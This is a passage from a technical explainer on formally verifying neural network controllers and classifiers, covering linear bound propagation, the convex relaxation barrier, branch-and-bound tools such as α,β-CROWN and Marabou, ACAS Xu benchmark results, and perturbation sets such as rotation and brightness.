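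The result is sound even if the search stops early, as with PyRAT's gradient ascent, but each step requires recomputing the bounds. Better lower slopes cannot help with the original requirement that the command never exceed 2.5. Both neurons have positive weights in f, so the upper bound of f depends only on the chords and stays at 3.

### What the bounds cost

To draw a chord for a hidden neuron, the verifier needs lower and upper bounds, l and u, on that neuron's value. Running the whole backward substitution for each hidden neuron, as though it were an output, gives the tightest bounds but accounts for most of the computation.

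An ordinary forward pass through a network with $L$ dense layers of $n$ neurons each multiplies a vector by an $n \times n$ matrix in every layer. This takes $n^2$ multiplications per layer and $Ln^2$ in total.

Bounding one neuron in layer k means carrying n coefficients back through about k layers, at a cost of roughly $kn^2$. The layer has n neurons, so bounding all of them costs $kn^3$. Adding up the layers gives

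$$n^3(1 + 2 + \dots + L) = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,n^3,$$

which is of order $L^2n^3$. Zhang and colleagues give the same order for CROWN. Computing both lower and upper bounds doubles the count but does not change how it grows.

Computing the bounds takes about (L + 1)n/2 times as many multiplications as a forward pass. For a state-feedback controller with five layers of 20 neurons, like the benchmark cruise controller, the factor is 60 and the total is 120,000 multiplications, a trivial number for a modern computer. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the factor is 5,500, so the bounds take 55 billion multiplications, compared with 10 million for a forward pass. This is still practical. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

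DeepPoly can reduce computation by giving up some precision. It can stop a substitution partway and insert the numerical bounds of the layer it has reached, or run the full substitution only for selected neurons.

### What a GPU changes

The bounds on neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute them at the same time. The layers still have to be processed in order, because bounding a layer requires the chords from the layers before it.

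Serre, Müller and colleagues present GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. GPUPoly first runs a fast interval analysis. If this shows that a neuron's input cannot change sign, GPUPoly can skip the computationally intensive substitution for that neuron. It also takes advantage of the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer.

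Serre and colleagues found GPUPoly as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks, but the two had the same running time on networks trained against adversarial attacks. Interval bounds on those networks are probably too wide to settle the sign of many neurons, which leaves little computation to skip. The speedup therefore depends on how the network was trained, and the worst-case operation count is still of order $L^2n^3$.

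auto_LiRPA, the library underneath α,β-CROWN, makes the method more widely applicable. It works on any graph of supported operations, including convolutions, pooling, recurrent connections and transformers, so researchers don't need to derive the backward pass anew for each architecture. It runs on a GPU through PyTorch, a standard deep learning library. Each operation still needs its own linear bounds, which are harder to make tight for the attention layers of a transformer than for a ReLU.

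Neither system changes the geometry, so a GPU computes the same upper bound of 3 for the two-input controller, but faster. Memory is still a limit for networks that take full camera images as input, because the verifier has to store the coefficients for many neurons at once.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that choosing better lines can tighten the bounds only up to a limit, short of making them exact.

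Salman and colleagues considered the best possible convex description of a single ReLU, which is the triangle bounded by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the chord. A verifier can keep all three bounds for every neuron, along with the equations of the affine layers, and use a linear programming solver to find the largest output that satisfies them all. This avoids the exponential growth because the solver never lists the combinations. The result is at least as tight as that of any method that describes each neuron separately by a convex region over its own input. Their framework includes DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN. They also proved that a rival approach based on the dual optimisation problem has the same limit.

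For the two-input controller, the limit is still 3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, both ReLU inputs equal 1, and the triangle allows any output between 1 and 1.5. The solver can pick 1.5 for both neurons, which adds up to 3, although the network's real output at that point is 2. The solver's constraints describe exactly how $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the measurements. The gap arises because each triangle, taken alone, allows outputs above the true ReLU value, up to its chord.

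To test how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with those of a strong adversarial attack, an exact solver limited to an hour per problem, and a fast CROWN-type method. The table gives results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each percentage is the share of images that the network misclassifies, or might misclassify, after a disturbance.

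| Training | Radius ε | Errors found by attack | Exact solver | Not proved by best single-neuron relaxation | Not proved by fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On a worst-case bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

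The exact solver's result is given as a range where it ran out of time on some images. In the first row, the best single-neuron relaxation fails to verify 26.4% of images, but at most 13.5% are actually vulnerable, so around half of its failures are false alarms. Solving the linear programs was far slower than the fast method and removed only a modest part of the gap.

The last row is different because training on a worst-case bound produces a network for which the bound is nearly exact. This is why Salman and colleagues don't regard the barrier as a problem for every application. But anyone who has to verify a controller without retraining it is in the situation shown in the first three rows. The network in the table isn't especially large. It has twice as many hidden neurons as the benchmark cruise controller, although it takes 784 inputs and the controller takes five.

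### Getting past the barrier

The limit applies to methods that describe a ReLU in terms of its own summed input z. One way past it is to look at the separate terms of the sum. For the first neuron of the two-input controller, the chord is

$$0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1,$$

which is the average of $1 + x_1$ and $1 + x_2$. Each of these is a valid upper bound by itself, since neither measurement exceeds 1 or falls below −1. By the same reasoning, $1 - x_2$ is an upper bound for the second neuron. Choosing the right bound for each neuron gives

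$$f \le (1 + x_2) + (1 - x_2) = 2.$$

This is the true maximum, and it proves that the command never exceeds 2.5.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops tighter single-neuron relaxations of this sort. On a standard set of benchmark networks, a fast algorithm based on them beat the strongest algorithm that the barrier allows. But a neuron with many inputs has very many such bounds, so the verifier has to search for the ones that help.

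The other way is to bound several neurons together. In the controller, $h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$, so the sum of the two ReLU inputs is at most 2. The triangles cannot use this fact, because each of them covers only one neuron. Now consider both ReLUs at once over all pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ that lie between −2 and 2 and add up to at most 2. These pairs form a square with one corner cut off. The function ReLU($h_1$) + ReLU($h_2$) is convex, so its maximum over this region lies at one of the five corners:

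| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | ReLU($h_1$) + ReLU($h_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 |

The verifier can therefore add the constraint $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$, and the gap disappears.

The verifiers kPoly (2019) and PRIMA (2022) systematically compute linear constraints that hold jointly for small groups of unstable neurons in the same layer, then pass these constraints to a linear programming solver. kPoly computes the tightest convex region for each group, while PRIMA approximates that region so that it can handle more groups.

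The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the group, because each ReLU can be on or off and a group of k neurons therefore has up to $2^k$ cases. A layer with 1,000 unstable neurons also contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, most of which will not improve the bound needed for verification. α,β-CROWN instead adds joint constraints as cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values, and carries them through the backward pass on the GPU.

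Semidefinite programming, a more general form of optimisation than linear programming, can also capture interactions between neurons in a layer. It is slow on large networks, and Salman and colleagues note that it is sometimes tighter than the triangles and sometimes looser. SDP-CROWN (2025) brings some of its precision into linear bound propagation when the perturbation set is a Euclidean ball. Suppose 100 neuron values form a vector of length at most 1. Their sum is then at most 10, because the values cannot all be large together. Bounding each value separately between −1 and 1 would allow a sum of 100. SDP-CROWN uses the limit on the length directly and adds only one adjustable number per layer, so the computation it needs is much closer to CROWN's than to a semidefinite solver's.

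Even joint constraints within a layer do not make every bound exact. Consider a network whose first layer computes $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for x between −1 and 1. At least one of the two is always zero, but the smallest convex region containing all the reachable pairs is a triangle that includes the point where both equal 0.5. If the second layer computes the smaller of the two values, as $y_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1 - y_2)$, the true output is always 0. A verifier that passes on only the triangle must report that the output might be 0.5, however precisely it treats the second layer. Removing this error requires constraints that span both layers, or a split into the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.

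### Bounding a smooth network as a whole

All of these methods approximate neurons or layers and then combine the results. If a controller uses a smooth activation such as tanh throughout, a verifier can approximate the whole network at once. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) does this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value, slope and curvature there.

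For an input within Euclidean distance ε of $x_0$, their upper bound is

$$f(x_0) + \|\nabla f(x_0)\|\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}M\varepsilon^3.$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x_0)$ measures the slope at $x_0$, λ is the strongest upward curvature there (or zero if there is none), and M limits how fast the curvature can change. The first three terms come from the network's actual derivatives at $x_0$, so only M has to be over-approximated layer by layer. Entesari and Fazlyab also compute two simpler bounds and keep the smallest of the three. One of the simpler bounds uses a limit on the slope, and the other uses the gradient and a limit on the curvature.

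The last term shrinks with the cube of the radius, so the bound works best on small perturbation sets. To cover a box of radius ε with n inputs, the method replaces ε in that term with $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, the distance from the centre of the box to a corner. This multiplies the term by about 11 for a controller with five inputs and by about 58 million for one that takes a 224 by 224 colour image. The method therefore looks much better suited to state-feedback controllers than to camera-based ones.

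## Exact verification by splitting into cases

The true maximum of the two-input controller's command is 2, but the best single-neuron bounds only show that it is at most 3, because no straight line can follow the bend in a ReLU. An exact verifier treats the two sides of the bend as separate cases. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it, but every unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

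### Fixing the signs

Once the verifier assumes a sign for the input of every unstable neuron, each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so the network becomes a linear function of the measurements plus a constant. The assumptions become linear inequalities on the measurements. Finding the largest command in one case is therefore a linear program, which solvers can handle efficiently even with thousands of variables.

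Each of k unstable neurons has two possible signs, so there are up to $2^k$ cases. Ten unstable neurons can give 1,024 cases, and fifty can give more than $10^{15}$.

For a controller with few inputs, most of these combinations never occur. The input of a first-layer neuron is zero along a line if there are two measurements, along a plane if there are three, and so on. With n measurements, k such boundaries divide the input space into at most

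$$\binom{k}{0} + \binom{k}{1} + \dots + \binom{k}{n}$$

regions. For a layer of 50 neurons and five measurements, this is about 2.4 million. Later layers divide each region further, so the total for a deep network is larger, but it can still be far below $2^k$.

### Three cases for the two-input controller

Branch and bound avoids listing every case. It computes a quick bound for the whole problem and stops if that proves the requirement. Otherwise it splits the problem in two by the sign of one neuron's input, bounds each half, and continues only with the halves that remain undecided.

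The command $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, where $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, must never exceed 2.5. The first upper bound is 3, so the verifier has to split into cases, for example on the sign of $h_1$.

If $h_1$ is negative, the first ReLU returns zero and the command is ReLU($h_2$), which is at most 2. That completes this case, so the verifier doesn't need to split it further by the sign of $h_2$.

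If $h_1$ is non-negative, the command is $h_1$ plus the second ReLU. Replacing that ReLU by its chord gives

$$f \le h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 1 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 3,$$

which isn't good enough, so the verifier splits again. If $h_2$ is non-negative, the command is $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If $h_2$ is negative, the command is $x_1 + x_2$, again at most 2.

These three cases cover every input, so the requirement holds. Checking three cases instead of all four saves little here, but settling a case while 20 neurons are still unstable can avoid checking up to a million subcases.

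The method is exact because it can end only by showing that every case satisfies the requirement or by finding a counterexample. It finds a counterexample when all signs in a case are fixed and the linear program still finds a command above the limit, because the solver's answer is then a real input to the network.

### Using a split without a linear program

Solving a linear program for every case takes too long when there are millions of cases. β-CROWN, published in 2021, instead uses the backward substitution from the previous section and adds each case's sign assumptions to it. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to this method.

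Suppose that in the case $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, the substitution has ended with the upper bound $2x_1 + x_2$. Over the whole input box this can be as large as 3, at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, but that point doesn't belong to the case. Since $x_1 + x_2$ is never positive here, subtracting a non-negative multiple of it cannot make the bound smaller than it should be:

$$2x_1 + x_2 \le 2x_1 + x_2 - \beta(x_1 + x_2), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

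With β = 1 the right-hand side is $x_1$, so the bound drops from 3 to 1, which is the true maximum for this case. Each split has its own β. Any non-negative β gives a sound bound, so gradient ascent can adjust the βs along with the slopes α, and a GPU can process many cases at once.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Earlier exact verifiers give a solver the whole problem as a list of constraints that define the network, the perturbation set and an unacceptable output. If the solver shows that no input satisfies all of them, the property holds. Albarghouthi calls this constraint-based verification.

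Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, without enforcing the link between each ReLU's input and output. Then it repairs the violated ReLUs one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if repeated repairs fail.

In the two-input controller, Reluplex would search for an input that produces a command of at least 2.5. It might start with both ReLU outputs at 1.25 and both measurements at zero. To repair the first ReLU, it can set $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.25$, which makes $h_1 = 1.25$ but $h_2 = 0.75$. Lowering the second ReLU's output to 0.75 then means raising the first's above its input. Because $h_1 + h_2$ cannot exceed 2, these repairs would go on forever if Reluplex did not split into cases by the signs of the ReLU inputs.

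Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If its input z lies between l and u, its output y satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le ua, \quad y \le z - l(1-a).$$

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver can then do the branch and bound. It starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the four constraints into exactly the triangle from the previous section. The solver therefore starts at the convex relaxation barrier and gets past it by splitting into the cases a = 0 and a = 1.

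The width of the interval from l to u affects how many splits the solver needs, because a narrower interval gives a smaller triangle. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, after tightening these intervals with its own linear bounds.

The encoding works because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that networks with smooth activations such as tanh have no general exact formulation of this kind.

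### Star sets

Exact verification can also resemble abstract interpretation. For example, it can use star sets, which are zonotopes with linear inequalities on their noise symbols, much like PyRAT's constrained zonotopes.

Affine layers cause no loss of precision, as with ordinary zonotopes. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier splits the star into two. One gets the extra inequality z ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged, while the other gets z ≤ 0 and has that neuron set to zero. This is exact, but the number of stars can double at each unstable neuron.

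For the two-input controller, the diagonals of the input square split it into four triangles. The command is $2x_1$ on the first triangle, $x_1 + x_2$ on the second, $x_1 - x_2$ on the third and zero on the fourth. Combining the ranges on the four triangles gives the command's exact range, 0 to 2.

The tools nnenum (Stony Brook University) and NNV (Vanderbilt University) both use this method. They try coarser sets first and resort to exact splitting only when those fail. If a property is false, NNV can also compute the complete set of inputs that violate it. This set is more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample because it shows how much of the operating range is affected.

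### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also leave the neurons alone and cut the perturbation set into smaller boxes. All neuron ranges tend to shrink with the box. The chord lies above the ReLU by at most

$$\frac{-ul}{u-l},$$

which is never more than a quarter of the interval's width. Smaller boxes therefore reduce the error at every unstable neuron, and some neurons become stable and need no approximation at all.

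For the two-input controller, three boxes are enough:

| Range of $x_1$ | Range of $x_2$ | Upper bound on the command |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2.4 |

It matters which measurement the verifier cuts. Halving the range of $x_2$ first would leave both halves with a bound of 2.67, so neither would be finished. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using the tool for control problems, describes two rules for choosing which edge to cut. The simple rule cuts the longest edge, which wouldn't settle the choice here because both edges have length 2. The tutorial recommends the other, "smart" rule in most cases, although that rule doesn't always help.

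Input splitting works well for controllers with few inputs because one split can affect every neuron, whereas splitting a neuron fixes the sign of only that neuron. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every edge once produces 32 boxes for five inputs, and far too many to process for a camera image. Tools therefore tend to split inputs on small networks and neurons on large image networks. PyRAT chooses between them this way, while CORA splits both inputs and neurons at once.

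Input splitting is slightly weaker than neuron splitting because it can fail when the limit leaves no margin. If the limit on the command were exactly 2 rather than 2.5, the three neuron cases would still prove it. Input splitting with chords would never finish, because the box that contains the corner $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ always includes the bend of the second ReLU, so the bound for that box is always slightly above 2. This rarely matters in practice, since an engineer can usually allow a small margin. Smooth activations generally require such a margin, because a piece of a curve is still curved however often the verifier splits it.

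### Why no method is fast on every network

Better algorithms probably can't avoid the exponential number of cases on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every ReLU network could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any of those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

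The proof shows that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Take one network input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true. The neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

returns 1 if A and B are false and C is true, which is the only way to break this clause. For every other choice of true and false it returns 0. With one such neuron for each clause, let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so that it equals 1 only if every clause holds.

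The inputs could still take values such as 0.5, which mean neither true nor false. For each input x, two more neurons compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1),$$

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that can always decide this quickly can solve any such puzzle quickly.

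The competition organisers use this construction as a benchmark of 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the benchmark tests verifiers for bugs, because the right answers are known in advance.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks aren't built to encode logic puzzles. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems within the time limits. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551. Most of the difference is in proofs, where α,β-CROWN found 1,982 and SuperSimple found 544. Splitting probably accounts for much of this, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

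Trained networks can be hard to verify, even after training meant to make them verifiable. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. Widening a CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 2/255 raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%, but the same change to a network trained for a radius of 8/255 left the share at 1.3%.

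The ReluSplitter benchmark shows this more directly. It takes an existing network and makes some of its stable neurons unstable without changing the function that the network computes. One can do this, for example, by replacing a value z with

$$t + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - z),$$

where t lies inside the range of z. The new network gives the same commands and has the same properties, but a verifier has more cases to consider.

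### ACAS Xu

The collision avoidance system ACAS Xu is the standard test of exact verification on a controller. The benchmark has 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible turn advisories. Unlike VerticalCAS, ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

There are ten properties. Albarghouthi's example of this kind of requirement is that the network should advise a right turn if another aircraft approaches from the left. Such properties cover a region of flight situations rather than a small box around one measurement, so many neurons are unstable at first. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 problems in total.

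When researchers first attempted these problems, solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 the competition allowed 116 seconds per problem. The table shows how many properties each tool proved, as compiled in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), which adds a new procedure to α,β-CROWN.

| Verifier | Approach | Properties proved | Total time |
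|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | Star sets | 139 | 213 s |
| α,β-CROWN with Clip-and-Verify | Linear bounds, input splitting | 139 | 169 s |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, input splitting | 138 | 281 s |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 137 | 1,484 s |
| Marabou | Successor to Reluplex | 134 | 1,342 s |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 134 | 1,567 s |
| NNV | Star sets | 70 | 2,631 s |

The times cover only the properties each tool proved. Many of the figures come from competitions in different years and on different machines, so small differences in time mean little. No tool in the comparison proved more than 139 properties. The other 47 are probably false, in which case a verifier can settle them only by finding a counterexample.

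nnenum's result dates from 2021, so exact verification of these networks has been practical for at least five years. The fastest tools now need one or two seconds per proof on average. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN examined 7.15 million boxes for its 138 proofs, or about 52,000 per property. That is a large number, but 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ possible sign combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

The 2026 competition still included ACAS Xu, with the same 186 problems. The benchmark is now more useful for comparing the tools' speed than for comparing what they can prove.

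### Reducing the number of cases

Recent work on exact verification has mostly tried to settle cases earlier or choose better splits.

The cutting planes that α,β-CROWN adds to its linear bounds can come from two places. GCP-CROWN (2022) can take them from a mixed-integer solver, while BICCOS (2024) derives them from the search itself. In the two-input controller, for example, the verifier proves that no counterexample has both ReLUs active. With the 0-or-1 variables from the mixed-integer encoding, this becomes

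$$a_1 + a_2 \le 1,$$

and in a larger network an inequality like this can tighten the bounds in parts of the search that the verifier has yet to reach. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a similar idea from solvers for logic puzzles, which record each failed combination so that they don't try it again.

Clip-and-Verify uses information that earlier versions of α,β-CROWN computed and then discarded. For the two-input controller, the first linear bound was

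$$f \le x_1 + 2.$$

The bound's maximum is 3, so the proof fails. But the bound proves the requirement wherever $x_1$ is at most 0.5, so the verifier can discard that part of the box and recompute the bounds on the rest. The command is at most 2.4 there, which completes the proof without splitting.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because it shrinks the input set but keeps it a box. Their complete clipping uses the same inequalities to tighten the bounds on individual hidden neurons, which gives better results but takes longer. Both methods avoid general linear programming. In one comparison, a commercial solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds per round, while the GPU procedure for complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds for similar accuracy.

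On ACAS Xu, complete clipping reduced the number of boxes by 79%, to 1.5 million. On a benchmark about the stability of a neural network that flies a simulated quadrotor, it reduced the number by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The running time fell by only 27%, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each remaining box took more computation. On a third benchmark, for networks used in databases and video streaming, complete clipping halved the number of boxes but nearly doubled the running time. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks.

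For image classifiers, where verifiers split neurons rather than inputs, Zhou and colleagues compared the share of test images for which each method could prove robustness:

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with Clip-and-Verify | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
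| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 83.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 88.9% | 100% |

The last column is an upper limit on the share of images that any verifier could prove robust. On the MNIST network the proven share is already close to this limit, but on the third network more than 13% of the images remain undecided.

The choice of neuron to split also matters. α,β-CROWN normally shortlists neurons using a quickly computed score, then simulates one split on each. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate two successive splits before choosing, but only near the top of the search, where a poor choice affects every case below it.

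In Marabou, their score counts how many other neurons become stable in each half and favours balanced splits. If a split stabilises a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is

$$\frac{ab}{a + b + 1}.$$

Values of five and five give 2.3, while nine and one give 0.8. Balance matters because the harder half usually determines how long the search takes.

The largest gain Davis and colleagues report, 57% more solved problems, comes from a single benchmark, on which Marabou solved 47 of 235 problems instead of 30. On another, the number rose from 82 to 94 of 120 with one of Marabou's existing rules and stayed at 80 with the other. On four networks that classify digits, the change ranged from three fewer solved problems to eleven more, out of 500. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN solved 619 problems across six image networks, compared with 617 before, and was 15–24% faster on problems that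 needed branch and bound. The larger gains in Marabou may partly reflect weaker starting rules, since α,β-CROWN already looked one split ahead.

Lookahead also takes time. It increased the time for one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, almost all of it spent on simulated splits, but reduced the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

None of these methods removes the exponential growth. Each level of splitting can double the number of cases, so ending the search $d$ levels earlier reduces the number of cases by a factor of up to $2^d$. The 96% reduction on the quadrotor benchmark is a factor of about 27, which corresponds to ending the search less than five levels earlier. A slightly harder problem, with five more neurons or input cuts to resolve in every branch, could cancel that reduction.

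One of the hardest control problems that Zhou and colleagues tried was to prove that a neural network controller stabilises a simulated quadrotor over a large range of starting states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to finish in three days. With complete clipping, it succeeded in about 22 hours, but it had to examine 1.1 billion boxes even though the system has only six state variables.

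## Which disturbances can be written as a set

A verifier can only prove properties for disturbances that are specified as a set. That set has nearly always been a box, which gives a separate range for each input. A box describes sensor error well but describes a one-degree camera tilt poorly, because the tilt changes almost every pixel at once. For disturbances like this, researchers use sets defined by only a few parameters, such as an angle or a position.

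### Boxes on measurements

For a controller that reads physical measurements, the sensors' error limits define the box. If a radar measures distance to within half a metre and speed to within 0.1 metres per second, those are the box's radii. The box is exact if the errors can occur in any combination. Otherwise it also includes combinations that can't occur, but the proof is still sound.

The radii can also be percentages. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark from Collins Aerospace in which networks estimate the remaining service life of an aircraft component from several hundred sensor readings. Its robustness properties allow between 2 and 16 of the readings to vary by 5% to 40% and keep the others fixed.

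### Pixel boxes, norm balls and patches

Researchers also call the pixel box of radius ε the L∞ ball, because ε limits the largest change to any one value. A Euclidean ball instead limits the length of the vector of changes. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a Euclidean ball of radius 1 allows one value to go from black to full brightness, but if all 150,528 values change equally, each can change by only 0.0026, about two thirds of an 8-bit brightness step.

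Both sets suit sensor noise and attacks too faint to see, but not movement. If a white lane marking shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels go from dark to bright, so a pixel box that covers the shift needs a radius close to 1 and contains nearly every possible image.

Mud on a lens or a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot. If its position is known, a box can still describe the change, with the full brightness range inside the patch and a radius of zero outside it. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) groups such patches with L∞ changes because simple linear constraints describe both. The properties in the VGG-16 benchmark range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 values. The affected pixels were picked at random beforehand, so a proof for one pixel does not cover the pixel next to it.

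If the position of the disturbed pixels is unknown, the verifier needs a separate box for each possible position. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels can be placed in an image of 66 by 200 pixels in 10,887 ways. If the disturbance is two single pixels anywhere in that image, there are about 87 million possible pairs.

### Brightness, contrast and haze

Changing an image's brightness moves all of its pixels together. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, use a standard formula with one number c for contrast and another, b, for brightness:

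$$x'_i = \min(1, \max(0, (1 + c)\,x_i + b)).$$

For a given image, each $x_i$ is constant, so the expression inside the brackets is linear in c and b. Two ReLUs can do the clipping, because min(1, max(0, z)) equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). An engineer can therefore place the formula in front of the controller as an extra layer. The verifier then analyzes a network with two inputs, c and b, and the encoding is exact.

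Uniform haze has the same form. It blends each pixel with a grey level A,

$$x'_i = (1 - h)\,x_i + hA,$$

where h is the density of the haze. Real haze hides distant objects more than near ones, so a realistic version also needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

Suppose a command depends on the contrast between two pixels and equals $10(x_1 - x_2)$. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 leaves the command unchanged as long as neither is clipped. A pixel box of radius 0.1 also allows one pixel to brighten while the other darkens, which can change the command by up to 2. For a command $a \cdot x$, a uniform brightness change of at most ε changes the command by at most $\varepsilon \left| \sum_i a_i \right|$, while a pixel box of radius ε allows a change of up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$.

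### Rotation and translation

To rotate an image by an angle θ, software works backwards from each pixel of the new image and computes which point of the original belongs there. That point usually lies between pixels, so the software averages the nearest ones, giving more weight to those that are closer. In the common bilinear version, a point with coordinates (u, v) gets the value

$$\sum_{k,l} x_{k,l}\,\max(0, 1 - |u - k|)\,\max(0, 1 - |v - l|),$$

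where u and v depend on the sine and cosine of θ. Translation, scaling and shearing use the same formula with different u and v.

The angle determines the whole rotated image, so the rotated images form a curve in the space of all images. A box fits this curve badly. Suppose a bright dot moves from pixel A to the neighbouring pixel B. After a fraction t of the way, A has the value 1 − t and B has the value t. Both values range from 0 to 1, so the smallest box that contains every position of the dot is the whole unit square. This box also includes an image with two dots and an image with none, although the two values always add up to 1 as the dot moves.

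Cutting the range of t into ten equal pieces reduces the total area from 1 to 0.1, because each piece needs only a square with sides of 0.1. With n equal pieces, the total area is 1/n.

Singh and colleagues used this idea in 2019 for what they believed was the first proof that a network withstands rotation with interpolation. They took an image of a handwritten 3, let every pixel change by up to 0.001, and then allowed any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. They made four attempts to prove with DeepPoly that a network with 610 hidden neurons always recognises the digit:

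| Boxes passed to DeepPoly | How they computed each box | Total time | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directly from the full range | 2.4 s | No |
| 1 | Around the results for 10,000 smaller ranges | 24 s | No |
| 220 | Directly from a range of half a degree | 5 min 52 s | No |
| 220 | Around the results for 300 smaller ranges | 7 min 59 s | Yes |

The second attempt used a fairly precise box around all the rotated images, so the box's shape caused the failure. The third failed because interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on the rotation formula, even across a range of half a degree.

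Later verifiers replace the constant limits on each pixel with limits that depend linearly on the angle. For the moving dot, these are exact. DeepG, also from 2019, computes them in three steps. It first samples some angles and fits the line that lies below all the sampled pixel values with the smallest average gap. It then bounds how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle. Call this bound L. Finally, it lowers the line, because the pixel's value may dip below it between samples. If the gap is r in the middle of an interval of width w, then it is at least

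$$r - \frac{Lw}{2}$$

everywhere in that interval. The smallest such value over all intervals shows how far the line has to move down. The upper line works the same way.

DeepG is precise but slow. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version, Super-DeepG, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The paper proves that the best line always touches at least one sample, so a direct formula can replace the linear programming solver. A GPU can then process all pixels at once.

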